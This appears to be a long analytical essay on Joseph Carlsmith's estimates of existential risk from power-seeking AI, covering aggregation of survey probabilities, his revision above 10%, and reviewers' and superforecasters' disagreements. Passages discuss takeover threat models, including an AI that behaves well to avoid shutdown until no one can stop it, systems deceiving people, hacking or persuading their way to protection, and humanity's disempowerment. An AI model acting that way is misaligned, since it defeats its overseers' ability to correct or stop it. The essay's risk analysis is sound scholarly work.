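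Readers on the forum objected to the 1.6%, which is a geometric mean of odds. It is calculated by converting each probability to odds, taking the geometric mean, and converting the answer back to a probability. This method gives very low probabilities a lot of influence. One commenter imagined a gamble that is equally likely to have a 1% or a 49% chance of winning. The overall chance of winning is the ordinary average, 25%, but the geometric mean of odds gives less than 10%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, the gamble is worth taking at 25%, but someone using the lower figure would refuse it.

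The ordinary average of the 5,000 products was about 9.6%. Bates replied that he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean and that his main point was the shape of the distribution. The commenter's argument is still convincing for a single probability, because a person who is unsure which of several risk levels is correct should multiply each level by its probability and add the results.

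Another commenter pointed out that the sampling was not needed to find this average, because when a program draws the answers independently, the average of the products approaches the product of the averages. Bates checked this and got 9.74%. The small difference is probably due to missing survey answers. The drop from 18.7% to about 9.7% therefore comes from using ordinary averages for each question, where the survey table had used geometric means of odds.

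Uncertainty about what credence to give the timeline premise widens the range of possible answers, but it doesn't lower the final figure as long as the errors in different credences are independent. Suppose a reader thinks the right credence is equally likely to be 30% or 100%. The final figure would be either 2.4% or 7.9%, and the average is 5.1%, the same as a credence of 65% gives.

A forecaster's estimates for different steps may well not be independent. One reply to Bates described a forecaster who gives 10% to each of six steps and another who gives 99% to each. Their overall estimates are one in a million and about 94%, which average 47%. But if a program picks each step's probability at random from one forecaster or the other, the average product is only 2.6%. This mixing creates many imaginary forecasters who are optimistic about some steps and pessimistic about others, when the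 real disagreement is between an optimist and a pessimist.

Bates tested how much this mattered by multiplying each respondent's own six answers. The ordinary average rose from 9.6% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to 2.3%. He accepted that his method might be lowering the result by about half, but thought an error that large was tolerable because the estimates were so uncertain. Extreme answers also had a large effect, since removing the top and bottom 10% of answers to each question raised the geometric mean to about 7%.

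These checks undermine 1.6% as an estimate of the probability, but Bates's observation about the spread mostly holds. A product can have a middling average even when most of the results behind it are low and a few are very high. His survey also suggests which steps cause that spread. Answers about disempowerment helped separate low-risk results from high-risk ones, whereas answers about incentives hardly did, because nearly everyone expected the incentives to be strong. Self-described experts also averaged higher on disempowerment than the full group, at 75.9% compared with 57.0%.

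Forecasters had published few estimates for such steps. Froolow (2022), in *Questions on databases of AI Risk estimates*, reviewed predictions on several forums and found that most concerned either the date when AI will be invented or the overall probability that it will then cause a catastrophe.

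## Can the timeline premise explain the rise from 5% to above 10%?

In May 2022, Carlsmith added notes to the report's abstract, introduction and section on probabilities, saying that his estimate had risen above 10%. He gave no new credence for any of the six premises and left the 2021 credences in the text. Changing the timeline premise alone could barely produce the new total. He later explained the rise by how dangerous APS systems would be, not by when they will arrive.

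"Above 10%" could mean 11% or 30%, and it is also unclear what the figure covers. In the section on probabilities, Carlsmith calls it his overall probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, which could include catastrophes that don't satisfy all six premises. If it does, it should be compared with the 6% or 7% he reached in 2021 after adding a percentage point or two for such cases, rather than with 5%. He also wrote that his "probability estimates" had shifted, and the plural is weak evidence that he had changed his estimate for more than one premise.

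### What certainty about timelines would do

With the later premises fixed, certainty about timelines brings the final figure only to 7.9%. The extra point or two for other routes might grow in the same proportion, since most of those routes also need very capable AI. Dividing the whole 2021 estimate by 0.65 gives

(5.14% + 1%) / 0.65 ≈ 9.4%

(5.14% + 2%) / 0.65 ≈ 11.0%

So even if the timeline premise were certain, the total would exceed 10% only if the addition were near the top of its range. With the full two points, the timeline credence would still have to be above 91%. This calculation overstates the effect of timelines because it scales up the whole addition, some of which covers systems that fall short of the APS definition and could seek power whether or not APS systems were feasible. If the addition didn't grow, the total would be between 8.9% and 9.9% even with certainty about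 timelines.

Raising the timeline premise from 65% to near certainty would also have been a much larger change than Cotra's revision of the same year, which added 13 points to her probability of transformative AI by 2050. The same increase would bring the premise to 78% and the final figure to 6.2%.

The rest of the increase must come from something other than the timeline premise. The table shows the conditional risk needed for the six premises to give a total of 10%, and how many times larger that is than the 2021 figure of 7.9%.

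| Timeline credence | Conditional risk needed | Compared with 7.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 15.4% | 1.95 times |
| 75% | 13.3% | 1.69 times |
| 85% | 11.8% | 1.49 times |
| 95% | 10.5% | 1.33 times |
| 100% | 10.0% | 1.27 times |

If the timeline premise stayed at 65%, the risk conditional on it had to roughly double. Raising the alignment-difficulty premise from 40% to 78% would be enough, but so would much smaller changes to several premises at once. For example, the total reaches about 10% if incentives rise from 80% to 95%, high-impact failures from 65% to 77%, and alignment difficulty and disempowerment from 40% to 47% each. Someone could make all four changes without feeling that they had changed their mind about any particular premise.

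The routes outside the premises could also account for the increase. Carlsmith (2021) discussed them with readers when he posted the report on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. One reader, Rob Bensinger, objected that 5% means 95% confidence that no such catastrophe will happen by 2070, which seemed to him "an awful lot of confidence". He suspected that splitting the argument into stages had made the estimate too low.

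Carlsmith replied that the premises covered most of what worried him. He called the timeline premise "fairly weak", meaning that it is easy to satisfy, and almost any catastrophe of this kind would make premises 4 to 6 true. The exceptions would therefore mostly be cases where the incentives were not strong or where safe systems were not much harder to build. He didn't think they made up more than about half of the risk.

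If these other routes had made up half the risk, his 2021 total would have been about 10% with no change to any of the six credences. But he gave half as an upper limit, and the percentage point or two in the report is only 16% to 28% of the total. Nothing he has written about the revision suggests that he changed his mind about these routes, though the new total alone doesn't rule that out.

### The reason Carlsmith gave

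Carlsmith explained the change a year later, in the essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He wrote that he had realised "fairly quickly" after releasing the report that 5% was too low. Given his 65% estimate for the timeline premise, a 5% total implied only about an 8% risk once APS systems existed. He would then have to be about 92% sure that humanity would be fine, even when faced with perhaps billions of machines that outperformed people in science, strategy and persuasion. He expected to be much more frightened than that.

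In this argument, Carlsmith uses his 65% estimate for the timeline premise without questioning it. He thought his 8% estimate of the risk conditional on that premise was too low, but he didn't give a new number or say which of premises 2 to 6 he had underestimated.

In the 2021 discussion, Carlsmith expected people who strongly disagreed with his total to disagree about particular premises, rather than accept his credences for them and object only to the method. When he later objected to the 5% himself, he started from the product of five credences and never traced the objection to any one of them.

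Carlsmith thought he had made a mistake about imagination. A distant danger can seem abstract even to someone who accepts the argument for it, and a probability given in that state may be lower than the one the same person would give up close. He illustrated this with GPT-6, in 2023 still a hypothetical future model. Suppose someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their overall estimate should be

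0.80 × 50% + 0.20 × 10% = 42%.

But before GPT-6 arrives, they may guess that a scary-smart GPT-6 would raise the risk only to 20%. They would then report 18% overall, even though they correctly judged how good GPT-6 was likely to be.

The error could cost them money. Someone offers them $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe, with the sale to go ahead only if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart. They expect to value the ticket at $20 in that case, so they agree. When GPT-6 does turn out to be scary smart, they value the ticket at $50 but have to sell it for $30. The example ignores the difficulty of collecting on the bet after a catastrophe.

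Carlsmith's 8% corresponds to the 20% in this example. The remedy is to imagine the future in which the systems exist, estimate how high the risk would seem then, and use that estimate now. This works even if the forecast of when the systems will exist stays the same.

One objection is that fear up close may be less reliable than calm judgement from a distance. A person with a phobia of flying will think a crash much more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate in advance to match. Carlsmith accepted that this was a judgement call. He trusted his future self more, partly because that self would have more evidence, and he thought he should also believe a future self who found the machines less frightening. This is reasonable, but in 2022 he didn't have that evidence, only a guess about how he would react to it. We can learn little from such a guess about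 whether alignment is hard or whether people could contain a system that went wrong.

### Faster progress as a possible cause

There is little evidence in Carlsmith's May 2023 essay that he raised his estimate because AI was improving faster than he had expected. He does describe becoming more worried as he watched recent developments, including ChatGPT, GPT-4, the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot and early attempts to turn language models into autonomous agents. But he dates most of this change to the six months or so before the essay, and he had revised his estimate a year before it.

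He also wrote that the newest language models had surprised him more in his gut than in his explicit beliefs. He had expected such systems to improve quickly and had no particular reason to think the trend would stop. Someone in that position may well become more afraid without changing their timeline forecast much.

New evidence could still explain part of the rise. Carlsmith asked himself whether he had learned enough between the two estimates to justify more than doubling the first, and answered "Maybe". Alternatively, he suggested, the first number had been wrong. Such judgements are also ordinarily unstable, which may account for some of the change. Katja Grace, who led the 2017 survey of AI researchers, suggested to him that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, so their numbers depend on which part that is.

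### The shorter version of the report

Carlsmith also repeated the new total in an abridged version of the report, less than half as long, written for the Oxford University Press collection *Essays on Longtermism*. His announcement, *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (March 2023), quotes from its conclusion. He thought it "more likely than not" that powerful AI agents would become possible and affordable to create and deploy within his lifetime, and he put the risk that he would live to see AI systems permanently disempower humanity at "greater than 10%".

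"More likely than not" is a natural description of 65%, but it would be an odd one for the 91% or more that an explanation based on timelines alone requires. This is only weak evidence, because a writer summing up an argument may choose a cautious phrase. The quoted conclusion also covers a slightly different period, since a lifetime need not end in 2070. Carlsmith used similarly loose words for the later premises, calling it "quite plausible" that safe systems will be difficult to build and "plausible" that people will deploy dangerous ones anyway. We therefore can't tell from the quoted conclusion which premises' probabilities he had raised.

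### When a rising estimate is predictable

Even if Carlsmith had made no mistake in 2021, he could have thought his estimate would probably rise for a while. A rational person who expects to be more worried *on average* next year should already be more worried now, but a small rise can be likely without changing the average if there is also a small chance of a large fall.

The 2021 numbers show how this works. If the timeline premise is true, the risk through the six premises is 7.9%, and if it is false, that risk is zero:

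0.65 × 7.9% + 0.35 × 0% ≈ 5.1%

Suppose that clear evidence about the timeline premise arrives before any other relevant evidence. The estimate then has a 65% chance of rising to 7.9% and a 35% chance of falling to zero. So someone with these credences should expect to become more worried, even though they think a catastrophe probably won't happen. If APS systems then became feasible and the danger didn't materialise, the estimate would come back down.

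Carlsmith borrowed a similar case from Grace. A person in a boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead, and knows that if there isn't, they will see a sign after one mile telling them so. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them. Their risk of death is now 8%. They expect to pass the first mile without seeing the sign, which would raise the risk to 10%, but they shouldn't call it 10% already, because they might still see the sign.

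This pattern depends on the order in which evidence arrives. The person in the boat learns whether there is a waterfall before learning how big it is. If they could hear from far off that it was small, their estimate might fall before it rose. With AI, researchers might find good evidence that alignment is manageable before anyone knows when APS systems will be feasible. Carlsmith thought people should usually expect evidence to move them towards the truth, so someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely should often expect to become less worried. He regretted not asking himself in 2021 which way he expected his 5% estimate to move.

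Nobody should also think it more than 50% likely that their credence will at least double, or more than 10% likely that it will increase at least tenfold. Suppose a person's credence is c, and there is a probability q that it will later be at least x times as high. Their average future credence is then at least q × x × c. That average must equal c, so q can't be more than 1/x.

The limit is especially strict for people whose initial estimate is very low. Carlsmith's example is the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million, and later considered even that too high. Anyone with that estimate should see at most a 0.01% chance that it will ever rise to 0.2%. If they expect AI to become very impressive, they can't also expect this to make them much more worried.

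Carlsmith gave the timeline premise a 65% chance, so confirming it would multiply his estimate by 1.54, the maximum the rule allows, which isn't enough to double it. If the premises were confirmed in order, the estimate would pass 10% only after the first three. He gave those three a joint probability of only 20.8%, and nobody could have settled them all in the thirteen months between April 2021 and May 2022. Weaker evidence about several premises could have added up to a doubling, but he didn't claim to have had such evidence.

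Carlsmith more than doubled his estimate soon after publishing it, and he thought it best to "just say oops" rather than keep the new number low to make the old one look rational.

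## Did the invited reviewers disagree more about timelines or about alignment?

The twelve people who published reviews of Carlsmith's report disagreed far more about how dangerous APS systems would be than about whether anyone could build them by 2070. But most were closer together on the alignment-difficulty premise alone than on timelines. The large differences appear when the probabilities of the five later premises are multiplied, because several reviewers were optimistic, or pessimistic, about most of those premises at once.

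Open Philanthropy invited the reviews, and Carlsmith published them, with some of his replies, in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* The reviewers answered a questionnaire that asked for a credence in each premise and a final figure. Ten gave their names. Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace are philosophers. Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Neel Nanda and Nate Soares work on AI safety, forecasting or governance. Leopold Aschenbrenner described himself as less familiar with the AI debate. Anonymous 1 is a software engineer on an AI research team, and Anonymous 2 is an academic computer scientist.

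The table lists the reviewers in order of their timeline credence. The last column is the conditional risk, which is the final figure divided by the timeline credence.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Alignment difficulty | Final figure | Conditional risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 10% | 30% | 2% | 17% (from unrounded figures) |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 40% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 15% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
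| Tarsney | 55% | 50% | 3.5% | 6.4% |
| Lifland | 65% | 75% | 30% | 46% |
| Nanda | 65% | 70% | 9% | 14% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 12% | 16% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 0.1% | 0.00002% | 0.00003% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 75% | 65% (product: 44%) | 84% (product: 57%) |
| Soares | 85% | 95% (defined differently) | Over 77% | Over 90% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 80% | 2% | 2.2% |
| Anonymous 2 | Over 99% (ambiguous) | No answer | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |
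| *Carlsmith, 2021* | 65% | 40% | 5% | 7.9% |

Four of these rows need explanation. Wallace did not give a credence for the last premise, and his other five multiply to 1.7%, which he seems to have rounded to 2%. Soares skipped the incentives premise, so his 95% assumes only that the timeline premise is true. Anonymous 2 may have meant "over 0.99%" rather than "over 99%" for timelines. Kokotajlo's six credences multiply to about 44%, but he gave 65% as his final figure, partly because he distrusted multiplying stages and partly out of deference to people more pessimistic than himself.

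### How far apart the reviewers were

The timeline credences range from 10% to over 99%, with a median of 70%. Ten reviewers gave comparable credences for alignment difficulty, which range from 0.1% to 80%, with a median of 57.5%. The two ranges are almost equally wide in percentage points.

Ratios are a better measure of disagreement, because the credences in the premises are multiplied together. The highest credence for alignment difficulty is 800 times the lowest, compared with about ten times for timelines. The larger ratio for alignment is entirely due to Thorstad. Without him, the lowest alignment credence is 15%, and the highest is about five times that.

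The next table shows the ratio of the highest answer to the lowest among nine of the reviewers. It leaves out Thorstad, along with Soares and Anonymous 2, whose answers don't fit all the columns. The last column gives the same ratio without the two highest and two lowest answers, so that no single reviewer determines the result.

| | Lowest to highest | Ratio | Ratio without the extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
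| 1. Timelines | 10% to 90% | 9 | 2.5 |
| 2. Incentives | 50% to 90% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 15% to 80% | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| 4. High-impact failures | 10% to 95% | 9.5 | 1.8 |
| 5. Disempowerment | 20% to 95% | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| 6. Catastrophe (eight answers) | 50% to 98% | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Conditional risk (premises 2 to 6) | 1.3% to 84% | 63 | 7.7 |

With the extremes removed, these nine people differed more on timelines than on any other single premise. Their estimates of the conditional risk still vary about three times as much as their timelines estimates, because reviewers who gave a higher probability to one later premise often gave higher probabilities to others. Kokotajlo gave at least 75% to every later premise, whereas Garfinkel gave 15%, 50% and 30% to the three in the middle. Replacing Kokotajlo's 84% with the 57% that his credences imply reduces the ratio from 63 to about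 42.

Reviewers who gave the same probability for the timeline premise reached very different final figures. Lifland and Nanda both gave it Carlsmith's 65%, but Lifland's final figure was 30% and Nanda's was 9%. Levinstein and Thorstad both gave it 75%, but Levinstein's final figure was 12% and Thorstad's was one in five million.

The median conditional risk among all twelve is about 10%, close to Carlsmith's 7.9%, and the median final figure is 2.75%. These medians are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think, because Open Philanthropy chose a small group of reviewers, and an academic economist who also wrote a review didn't let Carlsmith publish it in this form. The reviews also come from different times. Aschenbrenner described his views as of July 2021, but Carlsmith added Lifland's review in October 2022 and Levinstein's in July 2023.

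The reviewers' answers aren't fully independent of Carlsmith's either. They read his report before answering, and the questionnaire listed his credences. Four of them gave 80% for incentives, as he did, and Aschenbrenner said he accepted Carlsmith's numbers for alignment difficulty and high-impact failures. Seeing his numbers may have brought the reviewers' answers closer together.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wasn't one of the twelve, avoided part of this problem by choosing his numbers before looking at Carlsmith's. He reported in the Alignment Newsletter (2021) that his numbers implied a 3% chance of catastrophe by 2070. He then decided his estimate for premise 4 was too low and raised the total to about 4%. Shah was somewhat more optimistic than Carlsmith about possible remedies, but he considered the gap between their totals tiny compared with the uncertainty in both.

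### Reasons for longer and shorter timelines

Wallace had the lowest timeline credence, but his estimate of the risk conditional on the timeline premise is about twice Carlsmith's. If he had accepted Carlsmith's 65% for timelines and kept his other credences, his final figure would have been 11% instead of 2%.

Wallace suspected that people would need to understand an AI system's goals and motivations to build an APS system at all, and he doubted that they would teach it those goals through anything as crude as training data. This would help explain both his long timelines and his fairly low 30% for alignment difficulty, since engineers with that understanding would presumably know more about choosing a system's goals. But he expected things to go badly if alignment did prove difficult, giving 95% for high-impact failures and 75% for disempowerment, both well above Carlsmith's figures.

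Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel both expected long timelines and a low conditional risk. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, put the timelines premise at 25% because he thought the long-range planning that strategic awareness involves would be much harder to build than a human-level language model. He expected APS systems to arrive well after other very capable AI, which people could use to align and control the APS systems. Carlsmith agreed that human-level language ability doesn't imply such sophisticated planning, but pointed out that he was forecasting something more advanced than a human-level language model.

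Aschenbrenner calculated a final estimate of about 0.5%, or about 1.3% using Carlsmith's timelines, which is still only about a quarter of Carlsmith's estimate. His lower credence on timelines reduces Carlsmith's total by a factor of 2.6, and his lower credences for disempowerment and catastrophe reduce it by a further factor of 3.8.

Garfinkel didn't explain his 30% for timelines. In his answers to *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he wrote that alignment difficulty seemed to be the most important disagreement. His credences support this, since replacing Carlsmith's timelines credence with his divides Carlsmith's total by 2.2, and replacing the alignment credence divides it by 2.7. Replacing the credences for all the premises after timelines divides it by almost six.

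At the other end, Soares gave 85% for timelines. According to the Alignment Newsletter, he based his shorter timelines on a very different kind of argument from Carlsmith's, so it's hard to say exactly where the two disagree. Kokotajlo gave 77%, even though his median date was 2030, forty years before the deadline. He must have thought that if APS systems didn't become feasible early, they might well take a very long time.

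Aschenbrenner's timelines later became much shorter. *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 essay series, forecast AGI by 2027. Lawfare, which criticised such forecasts, notes that his definition of AGI centres on automating complex knowledge work like AI research. It contrasts these forecasts with a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of automating that kind of work only by 2060. AI that can automate such work need not be an APS system, but expecting it by 2027 is hard to reconcile with a 25% chance of APS systems by 2070.

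If Aschenbrenner had raised only his timeline credence, to 95% for example, his final figure would have gone from 0.5% to about 2%. But the new forecast also weakens two of his reasons for optimism. In 2021 he expected people to gain long experience with other advanced AI before APS systems arrived. He also wrote that the disaster scenarios relied either on many systems deceiving people for years or on "foom", a very sudden jump in capability. AI that automates AI research is one way such a jump could happen. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum took the essays to mean that superintelligence might kill everyone, and that "the good guys" should race to build it first. That paraphrase doesn't give a new conditional risk, but it describes a much more worried person than the 2021 review does.

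### Whether people could stop misaligned systems

In his review, Aschenbrenner argued that competition usually keeps dangerous agents under control. He described China as a misaligned and probably power-seeking agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, yet one that other countries still constrain. He also cited Amazon, which has great power and its own objectives but which society more or less directs towards useful ends. He expected the same of AI, because an APS system would appear in a world already full of other capable systems.

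Carlsmith replied that competition among powerful agents doesn't necessarily protect weaker ones. Humans compete and no single person rules the world, but chimpanzees are still almost powerless compared with humans as a whole. He imagined a future with many APS systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. They might be too evenly matched for any one to take over, while people could no longer compete with any of them.

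He saw two ways for people to remain competitive. They might learn to build aligned APS systems as capable as the misaligned ones or, failing that, rely on other advantages, such as weaker AI tools, better cybersecurity, existing military forces or control over computing hardware. Carlsmith thought the second would probably work only temporarily as the misaligned systems improved, and he suspected that much of his disagreement with Aschenbrenner was about how long it would last.

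Aschenbrenner had more faith in these other advantages. He expected specialised AI systems to defend computer networks against hacking, and thought it would be fairly easy to tell one AI system to fight another. If an APS system got out of control, the United States could stop chip shipments with its navy and destroy the data centres with missiles. Carlsmith accepted that control over hardware would help, but training uses far more computation than running the finished system, so a trained system might be a serious threat with only a small share of the world's computers. It might also hack or buy its way into others, or persuade people to protect it, and officials might not agree in time that they needed to act.

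They also disagreed about deception. Aschenbrenner found it implausible that many AI systems, including those controlling rival militaries, would all behave well for years while secretly working together. Carlsmith didn't think catastrophe required this. If nobody knows how to align APS systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one, so the failures will be correlated even if the systems never cooperate. He expected many of them to deceive people, but separately and for their own ends. The systems might also gain power without much deception, because people could find them useful enough to deploy despite knowing the risk.

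Aschenbrenner's other reason for optimism was that society tends to be too cautious about new technology. Authorities had paused the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine over extremely rare side effects, and no country ran trials in 2020 that deliberately exposed vaccinated volunteers to the virus, although these could have made vaccines available six months or more earlier. He expected similar caution about AI systems that began to misbehave. Carlsmith found this helpful, but mentioned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, as an apparent counterexample.

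Anonymous 1's low estimate of the risk depends largely on people responding to early problems. This reviewer gave 90% for timelines and 80% for alignment difficulty, both well above Carlsmith's figures, but a final figure of only 2%. The final figure is low mainly because the reviewer gave 10% for high-impact failures. Anonymous 1 thought warning shots (smaller accidents that alert people to a danger) and the corrections that follow them would usually prevent a trillion dollars of damage. Replacing the 10% with Carlsmith's 65% would raise the final figure to about 15%.

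Anonymous 1 thought there might be less incentive to build APS systems, because demand for machine learning could slow down, and that developers may need better control over how AI systems make decisions before they can make those systems more capable. The reviewer also rejected a comparison with climate change, arguing that far more people can emit greenhouse gases than will be able to build APS systems. These were reasons for optimism about avoiding a high-impact failure. If one did occur, the reviewer gave a 90% chance that humanity would be permanently disempowered.

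Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate was much too low. According to the Alignment Newsletter's summary, he didn't expect many useful warnings, because a system would have to be able to cause trillions of dollars of damage but unable to take over, and he thought this range was too narrow for people to hit in practice. Even if warnings came, he expected people to keep deploying risky systems, just as they hadn't banned gain-of-function research after COVID-19. He needed to assume only that people won't solve alignment in time, not that it is harder than every other technical problem humanity has faced.

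Carlsmith's view fell between these positions. He thought early, weaker systems might help researchers solve alignment, but he told Aschenbrenner that there may be few systems frightening enough to cause a worldwide moratorium but unable to seize power. No reviewer could test these claims against real APS systems, so their credences for high-impact failures and disempowerment depended heavily on which comparisons they found convincing.

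### Whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe

Aschenbrenner gave 50% for the last premise, compared with Carlsmith's 95%. He expected people to resist an obviously dangerous system, so he thought most systems that took over would have objectives close enough to human ones that nobody had tried very hard to stop them. His example was an AI system that maximises a country's GDP and neglects opera. Such a system might govern no worse than people do now, and could even do better at settling space. He also thought an AI might have better values than humans, since evolution, though a crude process, produced sophisticated morality.

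Carlsmith disagreed on both points. He thought that in most cases where people lost control, they would have wanted to keep it but been unable to. He also doubted that a system pushing GDP to extremes would still be good for people, because GDP might then stop tracking human welfare. He worried about AI systems whose objectives are unrelated to anything people value, and such systems needn't be evil in any ordinary sense. There is no evident reason to expect a system trained to maximise clicks to become moral just because a simple process produced it.

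Aschenbrenner may have counted some of his doubt about the last premise twice. His 20% for disempowerment already left out most of the mild cases he had in mind, so mildness shouldn't lower his credence in the last premise much further. Using Carlsmith's 95% for that premise would almost double Aschenbrenner's conditional risk, from 2.1% to 4.0%.

Tarsney put the probability of catastrophe at 80% because he thought it plausible that, if humans lost power to AI systems, they should have handed it over anyway. Garfinkel, who put it at 75%, similarly suggested that humans might refuse to give up power to AI systems even when they should, for instance while treating those systems as slaves. He also found it hard to picture the kind of disempowerment Carlsmith meant. Carlsmith answered that a small group of systems with a decisive advantage might take over the world, or that many systems might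 gain power in different ways over a short period, such as less than five years, without any coordinated rebellion.

### Whether training would produce power-seeking

Garfinkel gave alignment difficulty a probability of only 15% because he wasn't convinced that APS systems would tend to seek power. He accepted, in the abstract, that power is useful for most objectives (instrumental convergence), but he doubted Carlsmith's further claim that an APS system which misbehaves in any way will very probably seek power too.

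His counterexample is an AI system whose trainers strongly discourage violence and teach it not to walk through a door marked "FIRE EXIT". Training covers many kinds of violence but only one such door, so the system learns to avoid violence in general but not other fire exits. In a new building it walks through fire exits but doesn't hurt anyone, so it is misaligned but doesn't seek power.

Carlsmith found the example useful and agreed that this sort of flaw gives a system less obvious reason to seek power. He also thought that training directly against power-seeking might work, and called this one of his main sources of optimism. But it is hard to describe what to forbid. A system that had learned never to commit murder might freeze people cryonically instead. Trainers also couldn't punish everything that looks like power-seeking, because some of it, such as learning new information, is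 harmless and useful.

Garfinkel gave little weight to the fact that humans seek power. Human ancestors often benefited from violence, and he recalled high estimates implying that people who passed on their genes had committed an average of about 0.25 murders each. By contrast, AI developers would almost never reward murder, and they could often reward a system for letting people switch it off. He found it encouraging that many people treat horrifying violence as off-limits even though evolution sometimes rewarded it.

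He used a toy car to show that an action can be useful for many purposes and still be easy to train away. Starting the car's engine makes an enormous number of journeys possible, so most objectives one could define over its movements would favour starting it. But if people consistently punish the car for starting the engine, it quickly learns to leave it off. Finer control over its speed would multiply the possible journeys without making the car any harder to train to leave the engine off.

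Garfinkel also thought a personal assistant would have to change a great deal in training before it could conquer the world. Along the way it would probably make clumsy attempts at violence or manipulation, which trainers would notice and discourage. This argument is weaker for a system that plans, because it could try out bad ideas in an internal simulation that people can't interpret. He therefore accepted that planning might raise the risk substantially, although he was unsure how much.

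Carlsmith was more worried that trainers would reward good behaviour done for bad reasons. Suppose an AI system trained for science acquires the goal of learning as much as possible. It realises that harming people to learn faster would get it shut down, so it behaves well until no one can stop it. Its trainers see only good behaviour and keep rewarding it. He admitted that this was "a pretty specific kind of story", and said he would feel much better if he knew it would never happen.

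Garfinkel and Carlsmith disagreed partly because they used the word "planning" differently. Garfinkel used it mainly for a system that improves its general way of behaving by simulating the results, and he couldn't see how a simple network with fixed parameters could do this. Carlsmith would say such a network plans if it predicts the effects of its possible actions and uses those predictions to choose an action.

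Garfinkel also worried that the word "objectives" makes readers picture a single-minded optimiser. He gave the example of a person who spends most of their time at home playing video games. This person can plan and understands power, but has no urge to take over the world. Carlsmith replied that even this person would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars, and that the real challenge is to build something equally harmless that also outperforms people at science and strategy. But he conceded that some excellent scientists are otherwise quite like this person, so it might be possible to increase a system's scientific ability without making it much more power-seeking.

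Garfinkel considered it an open question whether making a useful AI system that won't kill everyone is more like making a plane that won't crash or a pair of trousers that won't explode. Planes crash unless engineers work hard to prevent it, whereas trousers don't explode even if their makers take no precautions. Carlsmith liked the comparison and said things would be "really looking up" if power-seeking wasn't a natural failure for APS systems.

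Thorstad went much further than Garfinkel. He gave 75% for timelines, but only 0.1% for alignment difficulty and 0.5% for disempowerment. Certainty about timelines would raise his final figure only from about one in five million to about one in four million. Even with Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty, his final figure would be less than 0.01%. He wanted a stronger positive argument for instrumental convergence, and he doubted that any loss of human power would be permanent.

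Thorstad developed this objection in later work. His 2024 paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show* examined attempts to prove mathematically that AI agents will tend to seek power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that neither these theorems nor less formal arguments establish what Carlsmith's case requires. He mentions technological doubts about the timeline premise, including some from his own earlier work, but bases his argument on what AI agents would want.

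Thorstad separates three claims that writers on instrumental convergence often run together: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that many agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently and catastrophically disempowering humanity. He thinks Carlsmith's argument needs the third claim. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An AI system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it may still care far too much about humans to disempower them.

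He accepts that training can give AI systems the wrong goals. In one experiment, an agent that learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys for their own sake and ignoring the chests. But he thinks such failures depend heavily on how simple the systems are, and that more capable systems with broader training will misunderstand their goals less often. As an illustration, he told GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up its research. It refused on moral grounds.

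This is weak evidence about power-seeking. It suggests that the model can recognise the right answer, but not that it would act on it if it had an objective of its own and something to gain. Carlsmith's deceptive science AI would give the same refusal, and Thorstad himself notes that a system that aimed to disempower humanity would have no reason to reveal its plans. His stronger point is that Carlsmith's argument requires severe misalignment, while most known examples are mild. This is a good reason to lower the credence for alignment difficulty. But doubts about the existing arguments can't by themselves justify a figure as low as 0.1%, because a claim may be true even if nobody has yet argued for it convincingly.

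## What did larger panels of forecasters find?

Larger panels also disagreed with Carlsmith mainly about what would happen once people could build APS systems. The panel that followed his method most closely was made up of superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on short-range questions in forecasting tournaments. They thought the timeline premise was more likely than he did, but their final estimate of the risk was 1%, a fifth of his.

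Good Judgment, a forecasting company, ran the project. The FTX Future Fund started it in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, working alone, answered almost the same questionnaire as the twelve invited reviewers. Good Judgment classed ten of the 21 as AI experts. It then moved the questions to a platform where forecasters could challenge one another and revise their answers, and other superforecasters joined. The final round took place in May 2023.

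| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Median, September 2022 | Median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Final figure | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

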